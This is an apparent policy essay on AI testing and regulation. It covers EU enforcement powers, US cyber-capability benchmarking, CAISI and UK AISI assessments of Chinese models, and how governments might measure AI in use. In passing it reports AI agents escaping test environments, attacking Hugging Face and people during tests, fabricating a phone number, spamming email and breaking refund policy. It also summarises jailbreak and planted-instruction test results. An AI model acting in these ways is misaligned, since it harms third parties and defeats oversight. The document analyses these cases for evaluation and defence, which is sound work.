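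A developer does not need the Commission's permission to launch a model, so these powers are not a release gate. Developers must document how they manage risk, but the burden of proof is on the Commission, which has to establish its concern before it can take a model off the market.

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Its first formal requests, in late August, covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already in use, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It sent separate requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building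 secure facilities to test models itself.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about models that had escaped their test environments, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says that the companies report incidents but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She says formal investigations could follow. Later that month several think tanks and two members of the European Parliament called on EU leaders to support the full range of measures, from evaluations to removal from the market. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results,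 because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times finding that the Act generally exempts testing before release. If that reading is right, Europe's powers are weakest before release, which is when the Hugging Face attack happened. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading developers. This could help fill the gap if the law gave those teams rules to enforce.

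The Commission has few people for this work. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports 36 staff in its AI safety unit, while the New York Times reports about 40. The Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that 38 additional people would begin monitoring AI companies, though this may be the same team counted differently. The unit has had trouble recruiting and had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Eight think tanks want a staff of 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

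The AI Office can also draw on outside expertise. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and a 60-member Scientific Panel advises it on evaluation methods (The Brussels Times, *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*). Engineers and contractors can report problems anonymously, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer. These channels may help a small staff decide what to investigate, but the Commission will still need its own testers to run an evaluation that a company disputes.

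A binding US rule requiring government approval before a model is released looks less likely for now. After the Democrats won the November midterm elections, the podcast host Rob Wiblin wrote that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass, but he doubted that a strong bill could get the 67 needed to override a presidential veto.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious drawback of a gate is delay, and most of it would come from reviewing every model. If each of the 100 models in the example waits 30 days, the reviews take about 430 model-weeks in total. False alarms, which hold 9.5 harmless models for a further five weeks, add fewer than 50. An authority that wants to reduce delay should therefore shorten its reviews before trying to reduce false alarms. It could start testing during development, so that most of the review overlaps with the developer's own checks.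 A gate might also offset some of the delay by speeding up adoption. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues find that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are holding back their adoption, so a hospital might buy a product sooner if it had passed an independent test, though the test probably would not matter to a teenager choosing a chatbot.

Critics can also object that thresholds go out of date. A gate for only those models that could complete an expert-level cyber task would have first applied to a model in 2025, and a year later it would probably have applied to most leading models, whatever their safeguards. A compute filter instead becomes too loose over time, as would a halt treaty's cap. Legislators could address this by defining the harm in law and letting the testing authority update the tests.

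Flexible rules give officials more discretion, which they could misuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make favouritism harder to hide, although neither helps much if the evidence is secret.

Large companies might also use the approval process to their advantage. One worry is that only they can afford to write safety cases. Exempting smaller models largely solves this, because a company that trains on a billion-dollar supercomputer can afford to write one. A more serious worry is that the leading developers employ most of the experts, so the authority may adopt their ideas of good testing by default. The best protection is a public staff able to disagree with an applicant on technical grounds. The Commission's unit has about 40 people and will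 find that difficult if several companies launch models in the same month.

Open models are the hardest problem for those who want models to need approval before release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues estimate that models with published weights are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. Once the weights are public, no authority can recall every copy. Even a government that can keep a foreign company out of its market cannot easily stop its citizens from downloading that company's open model. Open models seem to be the strongest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience over controls on developers.

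Before domestic developers publish an open model's weights, the authority can still require them to let testers retrain the model for harmful purposes. It can also use its tests of closed models as early warning about open ones. If testers find that a closed model can break into hospital networks, hospitals may have between three months and a year to repair them before an open model can do the same. The warning is much less useful if the authority keeps the finding secret or nobody pays for the repairs.

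## Assessing threats and rival countries' models

Supporters of race plans want testers to find out how much a domestic model would help an attacker who got hold of it, and how far behind a rival country is. Testers can use the same cyber range for both tasks. To assess the threat, they compare the domestic model with whatever the attacker could use instead, which may be a free Chinese model, while to assess the rival country they compare its best model with the best domestic one.

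### What race plans ask for

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known early case for a race. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of advanced AI development by about 2028. It could then test its own models and would have little need for a testing institute. But his argument depended on the size of the American lead. He thought a lead of a year or two would leave time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of a month or two would leave very little. The government takeover has not happened, so Washington still needs the companies' cooperation to see their models early.

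*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is a more cautious race plan by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It recommends that the United States stay competitive but opposes a crash programme to build superintelligence first, because rivals would probably sabotage it. A government deciding whether to sabotage a rival's project needs to know how close it is to succeeding. Finding out is mostly work for spies, since nobody would publish the model in question. The plan also aims to keep terrorists from using AI to make weapons, which requires testers who can tell the government which models would help terrorists do so.

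The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives both tasks to CAISI. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the plan directs the centre to study frontier models from China and publish evaluations of them. CAISI must also assess how widely people use foreign models and whether those models have security flaws or carry foreign influence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first results as proof that "American AI dominates", which suggests he also wanted the evaluations for publicity.

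### What a model would give an attacker

In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was about to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and has to turn it into the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier, scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.

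The difference was larger for the most serious outcome, in which attackers run code of their choice on the target's computer. The leading American models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. A criminal who stole one of those American models would therefore have gained working attacks on about half of the flaws.

But the testers had switched off the filters that the American developers put around their models. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past those filters, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) similarly found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused during 10 tasks that involved building an attack step by step. A weaker model that complies may therefore be more useful to criminals who cannot get past a stronger model's safeguards.

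Attackers can also make up for a weaker model by trying more often. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", UK AISI's 32-step network attack, in one of 10 runs, while the two best American models had completed it in six and seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with four runs for a model that succeeds 60% of the time. At the price UK AISI estimates for GLM-5.2, about $46 a run, 29 runs would cost roughly $1,300, a minor expense for a criminal gang. With only one success in 10 runs, however, Kimi K3's true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Each failed attempt might also alert any security staff monitoring the network.

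### Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a way to assess the threat from new models, but only for cyber-attacks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

Section 3 first requires a "classified benchmarking process" that measures models' advanced cyber abilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic spying and protects government networks) and the civilian cyber agency CISA build it together. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model. The NSA will both set the standard and apply it, and Tech Policy Press expects the opacity of the process to damage public trust. But publishing the test would show foreign governments which attacks the NSA worries about. NIST,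 CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role.

The order also asks the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered. If it does, the developer could give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The partners would get the model early so they could use it to protect critical infrastructure.

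Breaking Defense (2026) puts the 30 days before the public launch, but in the order they come before the release to trusted partners, which may happen much earlier. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government three days would still be within the framework.

Breaking Defense also points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking. That is true of any model the agency can obtain, including Chinese models with published weights, but the order does not require a developer to hand over an unreleased model. Section 3 also rules out using its provisions to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, though Congress could still pass such a requirement.

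A high score under the order mainly leads to help for defenders. Section 2 directs agencies to make cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate, available to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. This is a sensible response to a model that can find flaws faster than people can fix them, provided the repairs are funded. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for 2027. It also warns that a government store of model details and cyber-threat data would attract attackers.

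The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, and a White House official said that they had met the deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House did not release the document, the measures used in the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and it would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore could not tell how many models the NSA had designated, or whether any had come close to designation.

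Since then the administration has said more about companies' own checks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the June order, under which the government would examine models, with the September White House accord, which the president called "self-policing". On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

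On 3 December the force met the companies that had signed the accord. They agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor can check that a company's controls work, but it could not use the NSA's classified tests without clearance, so the accord does not replace the assessments in the June order.

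### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI has published its assessments of rival countries' models in far more detail. Five of these assessments show how its methods and findings have changed since 2025.

| Chinese models and date published | Main comparison | Tests of ability | Main finding on ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4 | 13 benchmarks, out of 19 in total | The best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
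| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss and the DeepSeek models | Eight benchmarks | The best Chinese model at its release, but behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in cyber and software tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in four fields | Similar to an American model six months older overall, and to one four months older in cyber tasks |
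| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with UK AISI) | Leading American models and GLM-5.2 | ExploitBench and "The Last Ones" | Well behind the American models, ahead of GLM-5.2 |

The 2025 assessment of DeepSeek also covered security, politics and popularity. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that CAISI had planted in the material they worked with. When testers used a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

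Models that score well do not always attract users, however. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was a better model than DeepSeek R1 but had only a tenth as many downloads in its first month. Kimi K2 Thinking was also heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. Results like these matter to an official deciding whether a ministry should use a Chinese model, but they do not show how far China is behind.

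To estimate that, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). This chance is 50% when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which every 400 additional points multiply the odds of success by 10.

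CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. DeepSeek's model performed much like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, however, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models that were only two months old, so the choice of tests changed the estimate by six months. CAISI's choice was probably fairer, because it fixed its set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of them were private, so the answers were less likely to have leaked into training. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

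A single figure still hides how much the gap between models varies by field. On one mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but on PortBench, CAISI's private software test, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI gives each field equal weight, but a reader who cared mainly about mathematics would see almost no gap. Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on its main cyber test from only some of the tasks. The method also assumes that one model leads another by the same amount on every kind of task, which is clearly untrue here.

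The comparisons of safeguards have a different weakness. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it left the American developers' filters on and added none to the Chinese models. That matches what a user would get from each, but it compares a commercial service with a model without added filters. To learn whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, it would be fairer to compare their models with an American model that has published weights and is also run without filters.

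CAISI serves an administration in an AI race, but its findings have not always favoured American models. In 2025 it reported that one American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. But in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and in July it found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models. The two later findings were awkward for Washington, so their publication is some evidence that CAISI reports what it measures.

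### From test results to months

UK AISI has also estimated how far open models trail closed ones, by finding the older closed model that each open model matches. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it tested models on 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its longer cyber ranges. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on the short tasks. On the range "The Last Ones", it got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to 10 months for most of 2025. The estimate covers only open models' cyber abilities, but it has become a measure of China's position because the leading open models are Chinese.

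Testers can instead calculate the gap from how quickly models improve. If the length of task that the leading country's models can complete doubles every D months, then:

months behind = log₂(leader's task length ÷ rival's task length) × D

The logarithm is the number of times the rival's task length must double to reach the leader's. Suppose the leader's best model can reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert four hours, and the rival's can complete one-hour tasks. The ratio is four, or two doublings. AISI estimated in February 2026 that task length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which would put the rival 9.4 months behind. The institute's November 2025 estimate was a doubling every eight months, which would put the same two models 16 months apart.

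| Leader's task length ÷ rival's | Months behind if task length doubles every 4.7 months | Months behind if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 8 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 16 |
| 8 | 14.1 | 24 |

UK AISI's estimated gap of four to seven months could reflect a small difference in ability. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the leader's models can handle tasks only about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's can. The institute has just six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, so a few lucky runs on them could change this ratio noticeably.

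The formula also assumes steady progress, and progress in 2026 was not steady. Suppose the leading country releases a model that can do tasks four times as long as its previous best model, which came out two months earlier. On the same day, a rival releases a model that matches the previous one. The rival is two months behind by release dates, but 9.4 months behind by the formula. Something like this may have happened in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 went well beyond both of UK AISI's trends. The institute warns that its finding about open models does not predict whether they will soon make the same jump.

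Neither method shows how long the rival will take to catch up, which depends on its rate of progress. If the rival's task length is a quarter of the leader's and doubles every six months, the rival will need a year to reach the leader's present level, and the leader will have advanced by then.

### Why estimates of the gap disagree

Differences in the test set-up can make equally capable models appear to have a gap between them. Suppose a higher token limit lets a model complete tasks seven times as long. If testers ran one copy with the low limit and another with the high limit, the formula would put the first copy 13 months behind the second, assuming a doubling time of 4.7 months. CAISI avoids the worst of this problem by controlling token budgets across models, but smaller choices also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower when CAISI tested it without the prompt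 its developer recommends. UK AISI did not tune its set-up for open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

Equal token budgets can also be unfair, because token prices differ between models. By UK AISI's figures, one 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one run with the American model, an attacker could run the Chinese one 71 times. If a model succeeded 3% of the time, 71 runs would give it an 88% chance of at least one success. But repetition does not help a model that gets stuck at the same step every time, so testers should report both the cost of a success and the success rate.

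Tests of released models are also a poor guide to the models that developers keep to themselves. Suppose American companies finish a model three months before they release it, and Chinese companies release theirs after one month. If the released Chinese models are seven months behind the American ones, the finished ones are nine months behind. If the Chinese companies wait five months and the Americans one, the gap between finished models is only three months. CAISI can download a published Chinese model and test it on its own servers without the developer seeing the questions, but it can't do that with a model in a Chinese military laboratory.

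These problems help to explain why published estimates differ so much. On 5 October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead at a record low of 3%, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure compares scores of 83.4 and 81.1 on LiveBench, a general benchmark, and cannot be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports the research group Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It suggests that the gap could grow to nine months because of tighter limits on renting advanced chips and stronger defences against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one.

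The size of the gap matters most to people who would use the lead to slow down. Dario Amodei's plan for pacing AI limits any slowdown among democracies to their lead over authoritarian countries. A fourfold difference in task length means a lead of 16 months if task length doubles every eight months, but 9.4 months if it doubles every 4.7. If democracies slowed down for 16 months and the shorter doubling time was right, China would pull ahead before the slowdown ended.

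Better measurement would not settle how large a lead is enough. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet fear of a hidden Chinese advantage persists, so "get ahead first" can always be a reason not to slow down. Supporters of a race could answer her by stating, before the next results arrive, how large a lead they want and what test they would accept as proof of it.

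## Measuring AI in use without blocking releases

A country can have the best AI models and gain little from them if its hospitals, firms and public offices use them badly. Supporters of diffusion plans want governments to measure how AI performs in ordinary work and pass the results to buyers and regulators, but they do not want a bad result to keep a model off the market. Narayanan's advice to policymakers, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, is "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

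### Why they oppose a gate

Much of the case rests on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that whether an ability is harmful depends on context, which a model often lacks. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask a model to scan social media profiles, pick out targets and write a persuasive email, and a marketing firm might ask for the same email. The purpose shows only in the attacker's own software, which joins the steps together. So a tester who examines only the model cannot settle whether it is safe. If the developer trains it to refuse such requests, it will either turn away the marketing firm or fail to stop the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters, browsers and staff training.

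This argument is weaker for an agent that carries out an attack from start to finish. When Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's "The Last Ones", it worked through all 32 steps itself, so it had far more context than a model that writes one email. But on a real network, even Mythos Preview could not have known whether the owner had hired someone to look for weaknesses.

Their other main objection is that a gate would concentrate power. If governments license the right to build or distribute capable models, or ban open ones, fewer companies will have capable models. More products will then depend on the same few models, and a flaw in one model could expose every product that uses it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models closely. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom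 based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, including forecasts of catastrophe. A gate that covered only the largest developers would probably add little to existing concentration, so the worry about power applies mainly to limits on open models.

Kapoor and Narayanan do not object to all testing before release. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Voluntary tests before release rank much lower on that scale than a rule that made every release wait for official approval would. They think voluntary tests could give defenders time to prepare.

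Governments still need technical staff under this plan, because so much about how AI is used is still unknown. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. They want more expertise in government, reporting of failures, protection for whistleblowers and early warning systems. They expect these measures to help whether or not AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

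The Trump administration wants some of the same measurements, though its first aim is to win a race. According to the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, the AI Action Plan calls for stronger evaluation and for wider use of AI across government. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists tasks that include supporting the science of measuring AI and publishing guidelines so federal agencies can evaluate AI systems themselves.

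### Choosing a use and measuring the whole system

Testers begin with a job that somebody wants done, because an exam is a poor substitute. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge, and lawyers spend their days on other work. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the easiest tasks to grade tend to be the least like professional work. Software can check whether a model has sorted legal requests into the right categories, but a court filing has no answer key because good lawyers would disagree about the strategy.

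The testers then have to decide what counts as part of the system they are measuring. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors an overwhelming number of false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. That information revealed the answer in the old records used for checking, but on a ward the tool had to warn doctors before they prescribed the drugs.

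Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the only sure way to measure usefulness is to build the application and try it with professionals in realistic conditions. A benefits office could do this by randomly assigning claims to staff with and without an AI agent, then comparing errors, time taken and successful appeals. Such a trial costs much more than a benchmark, and the office would have to repeat at least part of it when the developer changed the model.

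### Eight claims in a row

An agent that can do a job may still be too unreliable to use. Suppose a benefits office tries an agent that processes a claim correctly in 80% of runs. If the runs are independent, its chance of getting eight in a row right is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. A criminal using an agent with the same success rate would need only one success, and the chance of at least one in eight attempts is over 99.999%. So an 80% success rate could alarm a security agency and deter the benefits office. For a 90% chance of eight correct claims in a row, the agent would have to succeed about 98.7% of the time.

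The office also needs many runs to estimate the success rate precisely. If testers see 40 successes in 50 runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 66% to 90%, and the chance of eight successes in a row could be anywhere from 4% to 43%. With 400 successes in 500 runs, the chance of eight in a row is between about 11% and 23%.

However, the runs may not be independent. A second agent could also average 80% by always succeeding on four of five equally common kinds of claim and always failing on the fifth. Testers can tell the two agents apart by running each claim eight times. On a claim picked at random, the first agent gets all eight runs right 17% of the time, and the second does so 80% of the time. The second agent is a much better purchase, because the office can give the fifth kind of claim to its staff.

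The office's results also depend on how many of the agent's mistakes staff catch. Suppose staff review every claim and catch three-quarters of the first agent's mistakes, so that the office handles 95% of claims correctly. The developer then releases a version that succeeds 90% of the time, but staff come to trust it and catch only a quarter of its mistakes. The office now handles 92.5% of claims correctly, as shown in the table, which uses these invented figures.

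| Arrangement | Claims handled correctly | Chance of eight in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeds 80% of the time, no review | 80% | 17% |
| Agent succeeds 80% of the time, staff catch 75% of mistakes | 95% | 66% |
| Agent succeeds 90% of the time, staff catch 25% of mistakes | 92.5% | 54% |
| Agent succeeds 90% of the time, staff catch 75% of mistakes | 97.5% | 82% |

The office gets worse results with the better agent unless staff keep checking its work as carefully as before. A test of the model alone would show only the agent's improvement from 80% to 90%.

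### Reading the steps and collecting failures

Checking only an AI agent's final answer can miss a bad method. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), Kapoor and colleagues describe a trial on a real-world task in which the agent made up a phone number, and nobody noticed until the researchers read the log afterwards. In a separate project, AI Village, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend publishing logs and adding an automated monitor that raises an alarm while the agent is still working.

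Their trials also let people step in when an agent meets an incidental obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out software). That makes sense if the aim is to find the most an agent can do. A benefits office should count the same help against the agent, since its own staff would have to provide it.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), by Peter Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, defines log analysis as the systematic study of a test's inputs, the agent's actions and the outputs. The paper emphasises the agent's written reasoning, which ordinary graders don't see because they check only the finished work. Signs of unsafe behaviour often appear in this reasoning before the agent acts.

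Even a grader who reads everything has to decide what counts as success. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) separates three questions: whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected the policy, and whether it was right to commit to an action. A customer service agent might resolve a complaint by paying a refund the company's rules forbid. If the grader asks only whether the agent resolved the complaint, the agent passes.

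Researchers are still working out these methods. Kapoor's Princeton University publication list also includes 2026 papers on agents' reliability and on reporting flaws, as well as a new preprint, *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, by Felix Chen, Stephan Rabanser and ten others, including Kapoor and Narayanan.

Measurement has to continue once people are using an AI agent. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examines a firm whose agent conducts interviews. Between March and August 2026, three trainers scored 2,611 recordings of real interviews on nine groups of qualities, including how the agent handled interruptions and how quickly it replied. Such scores can change even when the agent stays the same. If a strict trainer passes 70% of recordings and a lenient one passes 80%, the pass rate rises when the lenient trainer takes over. The researchers could separate changes in the agent from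 differences between trainers because one trainer worked throughout the period and a second overlapped with her in nine of the 14 batches. A typical score arrived about a week after the interview, so a new fault could have recurred for several days before anyone recorded it.

Some failures are too rare for any trial to find. If the benefits office sees no serious error in 3,000 claims, the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 0.1%. Offices across the country could then make up to 1,000 serious errors in a million claims, and officials would learn of them only from reports. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to require such reports, because the existing AI Incident Database misses failures that journalists do not cover. Agencies would also need to know how often people use each system. Twenty reported failures would be much more worrying in a system used 1,000 times than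 in one used 10 million times.

### Standards and purchasing rules

Governments can act on this evidence when they buy AI systems. New York City, apparently after too little testing, offered businesses a chatbot that told them to break the law. An agency could avoid a similar failure by requiring a supplier to meet a set level of reliability when the agency's staff use the model, hand over logs, report failures and have the model retested after each update. A supplier that failed to meet these terms would lose the contract but could still sell its model to others.

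In March 2026 GSA and CAISI announced a joint project of this kind for USAi, a secure AI platform for federal staff. CAISI will supply tools and advice on methods, and help GSA run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. GSA and NIST will also write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. This is the part of CAISI's current work closest to what Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, because testers can watch a system in the setting where people will use it. But the announcement sets no minimum score and does not require agencies to reject a product that does badly.

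Governments can also use purchasing to strengthen defences. In the US, FedRAMP approves cloud services for federal use. After the Hugging Face attack, its head told companies that are slow to fix security flaws to stay out of government, according to a headline in Nextgov/FCW.

Standards could extend the benefit to buyers who cannot run their own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the example of small drones, whose use in the United States grew rapidly after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016. CAISI has started with test methods. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. CAISI hopes that better reports will inform purchasing, but it concedes that benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

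A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), goes further towards measuring use. It describes a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design an assessment of its own AI systems, whether simple statistical models or agents. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The method starts from what the organisation wants to achieve, so a hospital and a bank using the same model could end up with quite different tests. This flexibility suits the buyer but makes results harder to compare.

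CAISI also launched an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says agents should act securely for their users and work smoothly with other systems. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* says industry will lead the work, while NIST hosts technical meetings and looks for gaps. Companies know their own products best, but they could favour standards those products already meet, so buyers should also have a say.

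The most ambitious project is AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a testing platform that NIST launched in July 2026. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs it. Organisations can supply an unpublished dataset and a task, and developers can volunteer models for testing. Because NIST keeps the data hidden, a model cannot have learned the answers in training. According to NIST, the first three tasks all involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

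AITE is still small. According to NIST's road map, it began with three tests and results from one model, and will grow in four phases towards hundreds of tasks, at a pace that depends on capacity and interest. A public leaderboard will show each score with a measure of its uncertainty. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* connects the launch with calls for more realistic testing after the Hugging Face attack, but keeping the test images hidden does more to prevent leaked answers than to make the tests realistic. A police force that supplied its own images would learn which model read them best, but would still have to find out for itself whether its officers noticed the model's mistakes.

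### Harms that come too fast to correct

Measuring AI in use works well when harm builds up slowly and can be corrected. If the benefits office underpays 140 people before it finds a fault, it can pay them the difference. Measurement works less well for a virus that starts a pandemic, because nobody could call the virus back, or for a computer worm that spreads quickly. A worm that doubled the number of infected machines every hour would pass 16 million within a day, well before the interview firm's trainers had scored a typical recording.

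The incidents of July 2026 partly support this objection. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and UK AISI took three days to notice that agents in its own tests were acting against real people and organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected organisations to try a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important, and to shut it down and redesign it if it broke the rules. In both incidents, the agents did harm during testing, before they had been given even minor work. But a release gate would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, so the incidents are better evidence for controls on development and testing than for release gates.

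Kapoor and Narayanan answered the general objection in May, before these incidents. They concede that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI. They still prefer defences to restrictions, because rivals can match the leading models within months and open models follow soon after. A restriction delays attackers by those months, whereas a repaired hospital network resists them whichever model they use. For biological weapons, they propose better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

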